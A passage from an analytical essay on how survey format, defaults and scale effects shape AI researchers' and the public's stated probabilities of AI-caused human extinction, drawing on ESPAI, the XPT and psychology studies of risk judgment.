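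Coarse rounding can't explain those answers. A person who is nearly certain that the investment will be worth more than a given sum and rounds to the nearest 50 would say 100. The two papers probably disagree because they cover different subjects. Most people know something about their own retirement plans and their parents' wealth, while many know almost nothing about the stock market. In the 2006 interviews, 24% of respondents gave no answer to the question about mutual funds. Future health, the exception in the first paper, is also hard to predict. The share of 50s that mean "I don't know" seems to grow as people know less about the subject, and in how little people know about it, AI extinction looks more like the stock market than like retirement.

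Gouret also found that 50s made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers. Most of the others were multiples of five or ten, such as 40 or 85. Kleinjans and van Soest's model assumes that only a 50 can be a non-answer, and asking a follow-up question only of people who said 50 relies on the same assumption. An analyst who removes every 50 would therefore discard some real beliefs and still keep many uninformative answers.

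Coarse rounding is a less likely source of 50s in AI surveys because many of the answers are low. About three quarters of the ESPAI respondents who got the general version apparently answered 20% or less. Someone who rounds to the nearest 50 will answer 0 if their belief is in that range, and will answer 50 only if it is at least 25%. So a 50 on the extinction question probably comes either from someone who takes the danger very seriously or from someone who doesn't know.

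Some people certainly do take the risk that seriously, as the median answer of 25% at the February 2026 summit shows. Researchers with similar views surely also answer ESPAI, and deleting their answers of 50% would bias the results towards lower risk.

### Drift towards the middle

People who are unsure may move their answers toward 50 without answering exactly 50. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, found that people who doubt their own reasoning give answers closer to the middle of the scale. In one part of the study, 1,000 people estimated the percent chance that a $100 investment in an index of large American companies would be worth less than a certain amount in a year. The amount varied at random from $62 to $134, and the historical probabilities for these amounts ran from 1% to 99%.

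Participants then said how certain they were that their answer was within one percentage point of the best possible guess, given what they knew. Enke and Graeber call the gap between that certainty and 100% "cognitive uncertainty". It measures doubt about one's own thinking, whereas the first answer measures doubt about the stock market. A person can be quite sure that 50% is the right probability for a coin toss but very unsure that 5% is the right one for a market crash.

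Participants reported at least some cognitive uncertainty about 97% of their stock market forecasts. The more uncertain half of the participants overestimated unlikely outcomes and underestimated likely ones by more than the other half did. When Enke and Graeber divided participants into four groups by uncertainty, each more uncertain group's answers followed the historical probabilities less closely. The comparison of the two halves uses medians, which a few answers of 50% would hardly change, so many people's answers must have shifted toward 50%. Cognitive uncertainty also had little connection with having a college degree or with scores on a reasoning test, so AI researchers may show the same pattern.

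Doubt and poor answers could go together without one causing the other, so Enke and Graeber, in their 2019 working paper of the same title, deliberately made a task harder. A computer secretly picked one of two bags that held different mixes of red and blue balls, and showed participants one or more balls from it. Participants then gave the probability that the computer had picked bag A. In the harder version, they knew only a range for the mix of colours, although the correct answer was the same on average. Their stated uncertainty was about a third higher in this version. For every point that the correct probability rose, answers rose by 0.72 points in the easier version but only 0.21 in the harder one.

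Enke and Graeber describe the process with a formula, in which the average answer is

*a* = λ*s* + (1 − λ)*d*.

Here *s* is the answer that full deliberation would produce, *d* is a default that comes to mind before any thought, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the problem gets harder. With two possible outcomes, the default is likely to be 50%. Suppose a researcher would settle on 2% after long thought, and λ is 0.8. The researcher's answer is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 11.6%, which they might well round to 10%. An analyst who removed excess 50% answers would leave this one in, because it looks the same as a sincere 10%.

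If the formula is right, the ESPAI answers limit how strong this pull can be. The lowest answer the formula allows is (1 − λ) × 50, given by a person whose considered answer is 0. At least half the respondents to the general version answered 5% or less, so for them the default's weight, 1 − λ, was at most one tenth.

That limit depends on applying the formula to probabilities. The 2019 paper applies it to the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50%. The log odds of the answer are then λ times the log odds of the considered belief. In this version, the drift can multiply a very small probability many times over and still leave it small. For questions about inflation, share prices and household incomes, Enke and Graeber estimated λ at 0.59 for participants with below-average uncertainty and 0.24 for those with above-average uncertainty. With λ at 0.59, a reported 5%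 would correspond to a considered belief of about 0.7%.

No one should use the 0.7% to correct ESPAI. Enke and Graeber made their estimates by comparing answers with historical frequencies, so the estimates reflect ignorance of the facts as well as doubtful reasoning. Their questions also covered the whole scale, without focusing on low probabilities. But the two versions fit the idea of drift about equally well and lead to very different readings of the same 5%.

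### Even splits and the two types of ESPAI question

A natural default for someone who has no idea how to answer a question with two possible outcomes, such as extinction or no extinction, is 50%. On ESPAI's five-outcome question, someone who has no idea and treats the outcomes alike will give 20% to each, including "extremely bad".

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that judged probabilities lean towards an equal share for every event on the list, so the answers depend on how the survey's author divides up the possibilities. People who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but even specialists in decision analysis showed some. If AI Impacts had split "extremely bad" into extinction and permanent disempowerment, a person with no idea would have divided 100% evenly among six outcomes instead of five, and given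 the two together 33% instead of 20%.

Enke and Graeber tested the same idea with their bags. In the original version, the computer might have a 70% chance of picking bag A and a 30% chance of picking bag B. For another 300 participants, they replaced bag B with nine bags that had identical contents and shared the 30%. The correct probability for bag A did not change, but an even split across the bags now gave it 10% instead of 50%. These participants were no more uncertain than the original group, but their answers for bag A were about 4 points lower.

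The effect is real but modest. In the two-bag version, answers rose by 0.69 points for each point in the correct probability, which implies a weight of about 0.31 on the default. If the default had fallen by the full 40 points, answers should have fallen by about 12 points. Many participants probably still thought in terms of bag A against everything else. They typed a number only for bag A, and the computer filled in the combined chance of the other bags.

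In a parallel experiment with lotteries, splitting the "win nothing" outcome into nine lowered what people would pay for a chance of a prize by about 10% of the prize. Splitting had no clear effect when the lottery could only lose them money. ESPAI's respondents had to enter a number for all five outcomes, which may have made the five-way split more prominent than in either experiment.

A researcher with no idea should therefore answer the two types of ESPAI question differently, and might write 50% for the general version and 20% for "extremely bad". Such answers would help to explain why the single-probability questions had higher means. Someone who splits the probability evenly between good and bad futures, then divides each half equally, would give "extremely bad" 25%. Both 20% and 25% are far above the median of 5%, and either answer would place a person with no opinion among those who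 give at least a 10% chance.

Respondents who had no idea could also have skipped the single-probability question, but only about 5% of all respondents did. Kleinjans and van Soest suggest that people may find "50/50" more socially acceptable than "don't know". This may be especially true of experts answering a survey about their own field.

The published results suggest that most respondents did not split their probability exactly evenly. About 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 10%, and about 10% gave it at least 25%. An even split would put exactly 20% on that outcome, so at most about 28% of respondents can have split evenly. The true share is probably much lower, since that 28% also includes everyone who answered 10% or 15%. Drift toward the default must also have been limited for many people. Under the first version of Enke and Graeber's formula, with a default of 20%,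 the 42% who answered less than 5% must have given the default a weight of less than a quarter.

The five-outcome question also makes ignorance easier to spot, because five answers of 20 are hard to read as anything except "no idea", whereas a lone 50 could mean several things. Nearly every respondent answered both types of question, so an analyst could check what probability each person who wrote 50 had earlier given to "extremely bad". The 50 is probably a real estimate if that earlier figure was 45%, but probably not if the person had answered 20 for all five outcomes. Intermediate cases would be harder to judge, because a respondent may have counted permanent disempowerment as only "on balance bad".

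## Can people tell very small probabilities apart?

Most ESPAI answers are well below 50%, and many are near the bottom of the scale, where whole percentages are too coarse. Probabilities of 1 in 200 and 1 in 10 million differ by a factor of 50,000, but both fall between 0% and 1%. A respondent who believes the probability is 1 in 10 million and doesn't think of typing a decimal must choose between 0%, which means impossible, and 1%, which is 100,000 times too high.

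A researcher might answer 1% for an event that they would, on reflection, give a 1 in 10,000 chance. They may not feel much difference between the two probabilities, or they may feel it clearly but have no convenient way to report it. They may also take a scale from 0 to 100 as a hint that they aren't expected to answer 0.01. A finer scale would help people who have no way to report a small number, but not those who can't feel the difference. People who look to the scale for hints would find a new one in the finer scale.

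### Guessing how many people die of rare causes

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, tested whether people know how much rare events differ in frequency. They chose 41 causes of death with known frequencies from official statistics. In one experiment, students estimated how many Americans die of each cause in a year. The researchers gave each student one true figure as a starting point. Some learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and others that electrocution killed 1,000. The table shows six of the causes. The typical guess is a geometric mean, which is less affected by a few huge guesses than an ordinary average is.

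| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Chance of dying of it in a year | Typical guess, motor vehicle group | Typical guess, electrocution group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All diseases | 1,740,450 | 1 in 118 | 80,779 | 97,701 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 1 in 278 | 25,900 | 21,503 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 1 in 11,000 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Lightning | 107 | 1 in 1.9 million | 128 | 64 |
| Tornado | 90 | 1 in 2.3 million | 688 | 463 |
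| Botulism | 2 | 1 in 100 million | 379 | 88 |

The yearly chances of dying of heart disease and of botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, both round to 0% in whole percentages, but heart disease killed about 360,000 times as many people. In the students' guesses, that ratio was only 68 in the motor vehicle group and 244 in the electrocution group. They generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Some of this would happen with any uncertain guess, since there is almost no room to guess too low for a cause that kills two people a year.

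Students could write any number, so the answer format did not force these errors. In a second experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues showed 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters pairs of causes of death, and asked which killed more people and how many times more. The answer sheet displayed a scale that ran up to 1,000,000, so the format did not force low answers here either. Of the students, 96% knew that stroke kills more people than botulism, but their typical answer was 106 times as many, when the true ratio was 102,000. Only 37% knew that lightning kills more people than botulism, although it kills 52 times as many.

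The main trouble seems to be that people don't know the frequencies, not that they are blind to small numbers. When other students compared how often words appear in print, they did not underestimate the large ratios, so people can use big ratios on a familiar subject. However, the word task began with a pair that students judged very unequal, which may have encouraged large answers later. Rarity also mattered little in the death experiment. For a given ratio between two causes, people picked the right one only slightly more often when both were common. The drift toward a default answer that Enke and Graeber describe would flatten the guesses in much the same way as not knowing the frequencies.

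Some of the errors depended on how dramatic the cause of death was. Tornadoes and lightning killed about the same number of people, but the students' typical guess for tornadoes was five to seven times their guess for lightning. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected both uneven news coverage and the ease with which vivid deaths come to mind. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) returns to their study and attributes the errors to biased media coverage rather than biased thinking. Whichever explanation is right, AI researchers have encountered many vivid stories about machines destroying humanity and have no record of past frequencies to compare them with.

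### Numbers that mean little on their own

People can know a small probability exactly and still have little sense of how large it is. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told participants how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant. Participants barely distinguished plants whose risks differed greatly until they also received detailed comparisons with other risks. The paper explains this with Hsee and colleagues' concept of "evaluability", which holds that a number is hard to judge without something to compare it with. This is the most direct evidence that people can fail to feel a difference between small probabilities, though it comes from laypeople. AI researchers work with small numbers, which should help them understand "one in a million", but perhaps not judge whether it is the right probability for a catastrophe that has never happened.

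Some people treat a small probability as zero. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes a laboratory experiment on insurance in which many participants bid nothing for cover, apparently because the loss seemed too unlikely to matter. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that people give tiny probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them, and ignore them otherwise. If this holds for surveys, asking about extinction could itself raise the answers. But the research they cite, by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, is about how much weight people give probabilities when they make choices. Someone who correctly believes a risk is 1 in 1,000 can still pay too much to avoid it.

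Even skilled forecasters may have trouble telling very small probabilities apart. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) gave probabilities of catastrophe. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris 2023), written with the institute, treats it as an open question whether top forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. The institute planned to test whether their judgments of such small probabilities contradict one another, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where a right answer exists.

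### Changing the options on the scale

Research on violent behaviour gives much stronger evidence that people take the scale as a hint. Slovic and Monahan (1994), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, showed 191 people, mostly students, descriptions of 32 invented psychiatric patients. Participants judged the probability that each patient would harm someone within three years, and said whether the patient was dangerous. About half chose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The others had more small options: less than 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2%, 5%, steps of five percentage points from 10% to 40%, and "greater than 40%".

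Slovic and Monahan then repeated the experiment with eight of the patients and 137 forensic clinicians, mostly psychologists, who had practiced for an average of 12 years.

| | Students, steps of ten | Students, more small options | Clinicians, steps of ten | Clinicians, more small options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of harm | 44% | 12% | 41% | 19% |
| Answers of 10% or less | 11% | 65% | 20% | 50% |
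| Answers above 40% | 48% | 3% | 45% | 9% |
| Patients judged dangerous | 37% | 31% | 33% | 33% |

(The two middle rows use the counts of answers. Slovic and Monahan's own percentages add up to 68% instead of 65% for the students, apparently because of a slip in one row.)

The students' average dropped by 32 points with the new options, far more than it would have if the scale in steps of ten had only kept people from reporting small numbers. Only 9% of the students' answers on that scale were 10%. Even if all of those answers stood for beliefs near zero, correcting them would lower the average by about one point. The new options at 15%, 25% and 35% could lower it by another two points at most. By the same reasoning, the clinicians' average could have dropped by about three points, but it dropped by 22.

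Nearly half of the answers on the scale in steps of ten were 50% or more. People with such beliefs could have chosen "greater than 40%" on the other scale, but hardly anyone did. Slovic and Monahan concluded that participants treated the options as places on a rating scale and paid little attention to the numbers. Among students who drew a consistent line between dangerous and harmless patients, the line was typically at 60% on the scale in steps of ten and at 20% on the other. In both cases it was about 60% of the way along the row of options.

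The two scales differed at the top as well as the bottom, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from adding small options and how much from merging the large ones. A scale with a magnified section allows a cleaner comparison. *A New Scale for Assessing Perceptions of Chance* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2000) introduced one that enlarges the range from 0 to 1% to give people room for very small chances. *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale* (Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues, 2005) tested it against a standard scale in three studies.

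In the largest study, with 463 undergraduates, the magnifier scale lowered answers about rare events, as intended. It also lowered answers about events with probabilities above 1%, which need no magnified section. Answers were lower too when 222 patients with high blood pressure used it to judge their own chances of a heart attack and a stroke. People may have taken the large area for tiny chances as a hint that such chances are normal. That would explain these results, which a lack of room near zero can't. When the undergraduates received numerical information about the risks, the two scales gave similar results, so people apparently rely on the scale when they have little other information.

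Experience with real cases doesn't seem to remove this effect. *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) used real patients' cases, and clinicians again gave lower risks when the scale offered more small options. Replacing percentages with frequencies can also raise perceived risk. Slovic and colleagues found that people saw a patient as much riskier when they read "2 out of 10" than when they read "20%", probably because a frequency brings to mind frightening images of particular people.

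The argument that some people merely lack a way to report small numbers therefore depends more on the arithmetic of the percentage scale than on any of these experiments. Lichtenstein and colleagues remark that people would find it exceedingly hard to express a ratio of even 3,000 to 1 in percentages. That is surely true, but none of the studies measures how many respondents have a clear belief of 0.01% and write 1% because they have no better way to report it.

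### Comparisons with familiar risks

Lichtenstein and colleagues found that warning people about their errors did not make them more accurate overall. They told one group of students that memorable events and news coverage distort guesses about causes of death, and asked them to resist these influences. This group's answers were no better overall than those of students who had no warning. The typical estimate of the ratio of stroke deaths to botulism deaths rose from 106 to 135, but the true ratio was 102,000.

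Comparisons with other risks look more promising. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need fairly rich context to tell small probabilities apart, with comparison scenarios placed along the probability scale so that each evokes a feeling of risk. Lichtenstein and colleagues mention a similar proposal, in which familiar events mark points on the scale, and Morris describes tests in which forecasters judge whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. For a question about extinction this century, the comparison would have to cover the same period, since a yearly risk of lightning can't be compared directly with a risk over a hundred years.

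A comparison can also steer the answer. In the death experiment, students who began with the larger figure, for motor vehicle accidents, gave higher guesses for 34 of the 41 causes. *Measuring and Conceptualizing Perceptions of Vulnerability/Likelihood* (Windschitl, 2003) describes an experiment in which all participants read that 12% of women had a certain disease. They felt that women were more vulnerable to it if they also read that 4% of men had it than if they read that 20% did. A survey that mentions only lightning would probably push answers about extinction down, and one that mentions only heart disease might push them up. Several comparisons spread over a wide range should steer people less, though the choice of range would still be a hint.

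Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters practice with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, and that they be scored with a better rule. Many forecasting tournaments use the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome. In the version Karger and colleagues give, the penalty is 2(1 − *f*)², where *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If an unlikely event occurs, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a penalty of 1.96, and one who gave it 0.01% gets 2.00. Forecasters trained on Brier scores therefore have little reason to learn the difference between 1% and 0.01%. A logarithmic rule, which gives a score of ln *f*, would give these two forecasters −4.6 and −9.2. This gives forecasters a reason to learn the difference, but only for events that someone can eventually score.

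### Is a lower answer closer to the truth?

Lichtenstein and colleagues could call a guess of 379 botulism deaths too high because they knew the true number was 2. There is no such figure for human extinction. The patients in Slovic and Monahan's experiments were invented, so there was no true probability of violence either. Their results show that people's answers depend on the response scale, but not that 12% is a better answer than 44%. AI researchers would very likely give low answers if a survey offered them a list of options from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100, but the list would influence those answers as much as the percent scale influences the high ones.

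Lower answers can be less accurate. The magnifier scale reduced answers about common dangers as well as rare ones, so Gurmankin and colleagues advise against using it for high-probability events. A researcher therefore has to know whether an event is rare before choosing between the two scales, and it is disputed whether AI catastrophe is a rare event.

Windschitl warns against drawing conclusions from a mismatch even when the true probability is available. Some people may treat a probability scale as a scale of concern, and give a high number to a danger that worries them even if they consider it unlikely. Many answers also seem to be temporary, formed on the spot. In one of Windschitl's studies, estimates of the lung cancer risk from smoking half a pack a day changed substantially depending on whether the previous question was about non-smokers or people who smoke two packs a day. An AI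 researcher's 5% may be equally unsettled, in which case the researcher has no true belief for a better answer format to uncover.

These experiments apply only partly to ESPAI. Its single-probability questions have a blank instead of a row of options, so any hint has to come from the percent sign and the surrounding questions. But respondents have no numerical information about the risk, and that was the condition in which the format mattered in the magnifier study. Researchers who believe the risk is 5% or 10% can say so in whole percentages, and this evidence doesn't show that most people who write 5% believe something below 1%. An experiment that asks about extinction in both percentages and odds would test the effect of the format more directly.

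Comparisons within one format are more reliable than the numbers themselves. The patients' average risks on Slovic and Monahan's two scales had a correlation of 0.95 among students and 0.99 among clinicians, so both scales put the patients in nearly the same order. By analogy, comparing two dangers, or two years of the same survey, is safer than claiming that researchers put the risk at 5%. But the correlations are based on averages for different patients, so they don't show that a scale ranks individual respondents correctly from least to most worried.

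Karger and colleagues recommend checking whether answers are logically consistent when nobody can check their accuracy. A survey could ask for the overall chance that AI causes extinction, then for the chance of each of eight mutually exclusive ways it might happen. Someone who answers 2% overall and 1% for each way has contradicted themselves, because the eight add up to 8%. That person may be using "1%" to mean "very unlikely". The check would reveal this habit, but it couldn't show whether the overall figure should be 8%, 2% or something far smaller.

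## Would AI researchers say far less than 5% if asked in odds?

In a survey attached to the XPT, members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction first in percentages and later in odds, and their median answer fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million. Their percentages had been close to those of experts, so the drop is the main reason to suspect that AI researchers' 5% in ESPAI also depends on the format.

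### The public survey

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey alongside its tournament, putting some of the same questions to 912 college graduates for comparison. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They came largely from Britain and the United States, according to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. In the tournament, specialists and superforecasters held discussions for four months, but neither group changed the other's views much, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025).

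The graduates' median was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The AI figure is between the tournament's medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director said his first thought about the survey was that the institute could have skipped the experts and "just asked random people on the internet".

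The institute then went back to the same people and showed them ten events with their probabilities, including a coin toss landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| Event by 2100 | Median in percent | The same in odds | Median in the second survey | Second median is smaller by a factor of |
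|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

As a percentage, 1 in 30 million is about 0.0000033%. The new median for all causes implies that human extinction by 2100 is fifty times less likely than a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime. But the graduates' view of AI relative to other dangers changed little. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes when answers were given in percentages, and half when they were given in odds.

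The institute also asked the graduates to predict the year of extinction, and Williams reports a median answer of 2500. If the risk is the same every year and extinction becomes as likely as not by 2500, the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 11%. If the chance by 2100 were instead 1 in 15 million, extinction would take about 800 million years to become as likely as not. The median date fits the answers given as percentages far better than those given as odds.

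The date is weak evidence, though. A reader of Williams's post suggested that people pictured an extinction scenario or two and gave the year it happened. The graduates also predicted that only 9 billion more people would ever be born. At the current rate of roughly 130 million births a year, the world would reach that number in the early 2090s, four centuries before the date they gave for extinction. They seem to have had trouble with large numbers in general, and answering in the form "1 in X" requires a large number.

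### How many people changed their answers?

A median can fall almost to zero even if nearly half of the respondents repeat their first answer. Suppose 48 people out of 100 answer 1%, four answer 2% and 48 answer 10%. The median is 2% and the mean is 5.4%. In the second survey, everyone who said 1% and three of those who said 2% switch to 1 in 30 million, while the other 49 people repeat their first answer. The median falls to 1 in 30 million, but the mean is still 4.8%.

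The real answers surely didn't split so neatly. But we can't tell from the two medians whether people who first wrote 10% or 20% also lowered their answers, or whether most of the change came from people who had written 0%, 1% or 2%. Matching each person's two answers would settle this. It matters for ESPAI because 47% of the researchers who got the general version answered at least 10%. If all of them kept their answers and everyone else switched to odds of one in millions, the median would still fall to one in millions.

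### Three changes at once

The second survey used a different answer format and different examples, and it came after the first. Any of these differences could have lowered the answers.

The odds format may by itself lower researchers' estimates, because "1 in 20" sounds more alarming than "5%". *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a risk as smaller when they read it as a percentage. Someone who wants to convey that a risk is slight may therefore accept "1%" but find "1 in 100" too alarming and give much longer odds. This is a guess about how respondents behave, since the evidence is about people who read probabilities rather than give them. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* adds that we mostly see odds used for rare events such as lottery wins, and percentages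 for open contests such as elections.

A simpler explanation, that tiny numbers are inconvenient to write as percentages, can be at most part of the answer. The first survey also asked about extinction by AI before 2030, and the median answer was 0.001%, so some respondents were willing to use several decimal places.

Asking for odds as "1 in X" has its own problems. If X must be a whole number, respondents can't give a probability between 50% and 100%, such as 70%. They can't answer zero either, so someone who considers extinction impossible has to make up a huge X. Respondents may also overlook that a larger X means a smaller chance, and write a big number to express a big danger.

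The examples may have mattered more than the format. Karger describes further work in which the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, and several people then gave extinction the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was very low, much as Slovic and Monahan's participants seem to have treated numbers as places on a rating scale. In the original list, the chance of becoming president was 1 in 10 million. The median answers of 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million were just below it, as one would expect if many people were thinking "even less likely than that".

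Finally, the respondents had already answered once. When they were shown a list of rare events and asked again, they may reasonably have suspected that their first number was too high. They also had more time to think, which might have lowered their answers in any format.

### An experiment that would separate them

To tell these causes apart, researchers could randomly assign people to five groups and ask each person only once. Two of the groups below follow suggestions by commenters on the institute's announcement.

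| Group | Answer format | Examples shown |
|---|---|---|
| A | percent | none |
| B | percent | rare events, such as death by lightning at 0.0003% |
| C | 1 in X | none |
| D | 1 in X | rare events, such as death by lightning at 1 in 300,000 |
| E | 1 in X | common events only, such as rolling a five at 1 in 6 |

The difference between groups A and C would show the effect of the odds format alone, and the difference between A and B would show the effect of the examples alone. If D's answers were far below E's, respondents would be following the range of the examples. Asking group A the same percentage question again a few weeks later could measure the effect of being asked twice.

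One commenter expected the examples to have a larger effect than the odds format and offered a small bet on it. Another expected answers in odds to stay low even with hardly any examples.

AI Impacts could fit this into ESPAI with little extra work. The 1,321 people who got the general version in 2023 would make five groups of about 264. The difference between any two groups in the share answering below 1% would have a standard error of at most about 4 percentage points, so a shift large enough to cast doubt on the median would be clear.

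The results would be easier to interpret if each person then saw their answer in the other format and said whether they stood by it. A researcher who writes 5%, sees "1 in 20" and keeps it has probably thought about the number. One who writes 1 in a million, sees "0.0001%" and changes it to 2% never had a settled figure.

### From the public to AI researchers

The argument against ESPAI's median is that 5% is close to the 2% graduates gave. If those graduates were ready to say 1 in 30 million a little later, AI researchers might also give a far smaller number when asked in odds. Dividing 5% by the same factor of 600,000 gives 1 in 12 million. Karger does not go that far, but says the result should give pause to anyone who takes the tournament's 0.3% or 3% as correct.

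Karger's example is Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. Asked on a New York Times podcast for the probability that AI causes human extinction, Khan said she was optimistic and, in Karger's paraphrase, answered "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." She apparently meant 15% to be reassuring. A researcher could likewise write 5% to say that the danger is small but deserves attention, without having compared that number with 1% or 0.1%.

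Similar answers can have different causes, however. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the whole team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's own participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than the public.

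That defence is stronger for the tournament's experts than for ESPAI's respondents. The experts had volunteered for months of forecasting, and about 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where people often discuss the probability of extinction. ESPAI takes about 15 minutes. Only 10.3% of its 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, according to AI Impacts. Many of the others had probably never estimated the probability of extinction before taking the survey.

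The effect would matter even if it were much weaker among experts than among the graduates, whose median for AI fell by almost six factors of ten. The commenter who first raised the issue pointed out that experts could be far more resistant than the public and still lower their estimates by four factors of ten, which would turn 5% into 1 in 200,000. A fivefold drop would bring ESPAI's median down to 1%, and that is only about an eighth of the graduates' drop when counted in factors of ten.

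### AI Impacts' replies

Katja Grace answers this objection in AI Impacts' FAQ. She argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001%, but feels they should enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Grace accepts that many of the 0s and 1s in ESPAI probably stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but says that correcting them would not change the median and would hardly change the mean. Even if 30% of respondents had written 1 and meant practically zero, the mean would fall by only 0.3 percentage points.

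This is a good reply to the claim that the percent format has no room for small beliefs, but not to the claim that people take the scale as a hint. Someone who only feels that catastrophe is unlikely but possible will pick a number near the bottom of the 0 to 100 range, and 5 fits that feeling as well as 1. The graduates could also have typed 0 or 1, but at least half of them gave extinction 5% or more, while at least half of the answers in the second survey were 1 in 15 million or less.

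Grace argues that the higher answers make it hard to read 5% as really meaning less than 1%. Many researchers gave answers such as 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if these were all confused attempts to write something minuscule. It would be just as odd if the high answers were sincere and the 5s were not, because then many researchers would believe more than 10% and very few would believe anything near 5%.

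That second possibility is at least conceivable. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. According to Karger, the worried group put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%, with nothing in between. These people don't represent researchers in general, but the wider field might also be split into a worried camp and a dismissive camp. Its survey answers could still look smooth if the dismissive researchers wrote 1, 2 or 5 to be polite about a risk they consider remote.

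A single distortion could also affect every answer except 50%, as in the log-odds version of Enke and Graeber's formula for drift toward the middle. With λ at 0.226, a considered belief of 1 in 30 million becomes an answer of 2%, which matches the graduates. The same λ turns 1 in 17,000 into 10% and 2.3% into 30%. Such a distortion would leave no gap in the distribution of answers, so the distribution's shape can't rule it out. But the formula also implies that a researcher who writes 30% has a considered belief of about 2%, which is hard to believe of people who work with probabilities every day.

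The response format can affect high answers too, but changing the options only about halved the average answer from Slovic and Monahan's clinicians, which is far less than a 600,000-fold drop. Grace's argument from the high answers therefore makes it unlikely that everyone's number is inflated by a huge factor. The argument gives much weaker support to the median, because the median could fall a long way if only the less worried half of researchers changed their answers.

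The next reply is that the effect is extreme and surprising and, to Grace's knowledge, has been observed only once. This is a sound reason not to apply the public's ratio to anyone else. But the general idea that answers depend on the question's format has much wider support, including from the magnifier scale, so it would be surprising if a second study found no effect, though the effect might well be much smaller.

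Grace adds that even if the low answers turned up again, they would not necessarily be more reliable than the usual ones. Karger's further work supports this. If people simply choose the lowest number on the list, then the examples led them to 1 in 30 million, just as the percent format may lead people to answer 2%. Karger suggests that these people are either very poor judges of small probabilities or just trying to say "very low", and isn't sure how much to learn from them. If they just mean "very low", they have no exact probability to report in either format.

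The last reply is that if a few examples of rare events were enough to lower people's estimates for good, Grace would expect researchers to lower theirs as they thought more about AI and came across other small probabilities. But ESPAI respondents who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought gave probabilities similar to, and somewhat higher than, those of respondents who had thought about it less.

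This is also some evidence against the hint explanation. The magnifier study found that the format made little difference once people had numerical information about a risk. If the percent scale mainly inflates the answers of people without an opinion, people with opinions should give lower numbers, and they don't. But people who already find the danger plausible may think about it more, which could hide a real drop in estimates among those who think it over. People can also read about AI for years without comparing the risk of extinction with the risk from lightning, and those who discuss these risks usually use percentages.

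Following the same people over time avoids part of this problem. During the XPT, the experts' median for extinction by AI fell from 6% to 3%, though the news may have contributed as well as the debate. The 22 participants in the later project spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question, and the two sides barely moved towards each other. Prolonged thought about AI may therefore halve an estimate or leave it unchanged, but there is no sign that it reduces one by a factor of thousands. The sceptics in that project gave 0.1% for catastrophe by 2100 but 30% for a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, which shows that people can give both small and large percentages when they have a view.

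Together, the replies make it implausible that AI researchers in general believe the odds are one in millions and write 5% by accident. A smaller shift is still quite possible. A median of 1% or 0.5% if the question asked for odds would be consistent with everything Grace says about the high answers and about people who have thought hard about the subject, because about half of ESPAI's respondents gave low answers and most of them had no special interest in it.

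### Tests on questions with known answers

Researchers can at least check which way of asking gives more accurate answers for rare events with known frequencies. The institute has started a large experiment of this kind under Pavel Atanasov, who also worked on the 2022 paper with Karger and Tetlock. Participants might estimate how likely a person is to die from lightning or a falling fridge. In September 2024 Karger said some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. The team had collected only a few hundred people's forecasts by then, and Karger did not know whether the finding would hold.

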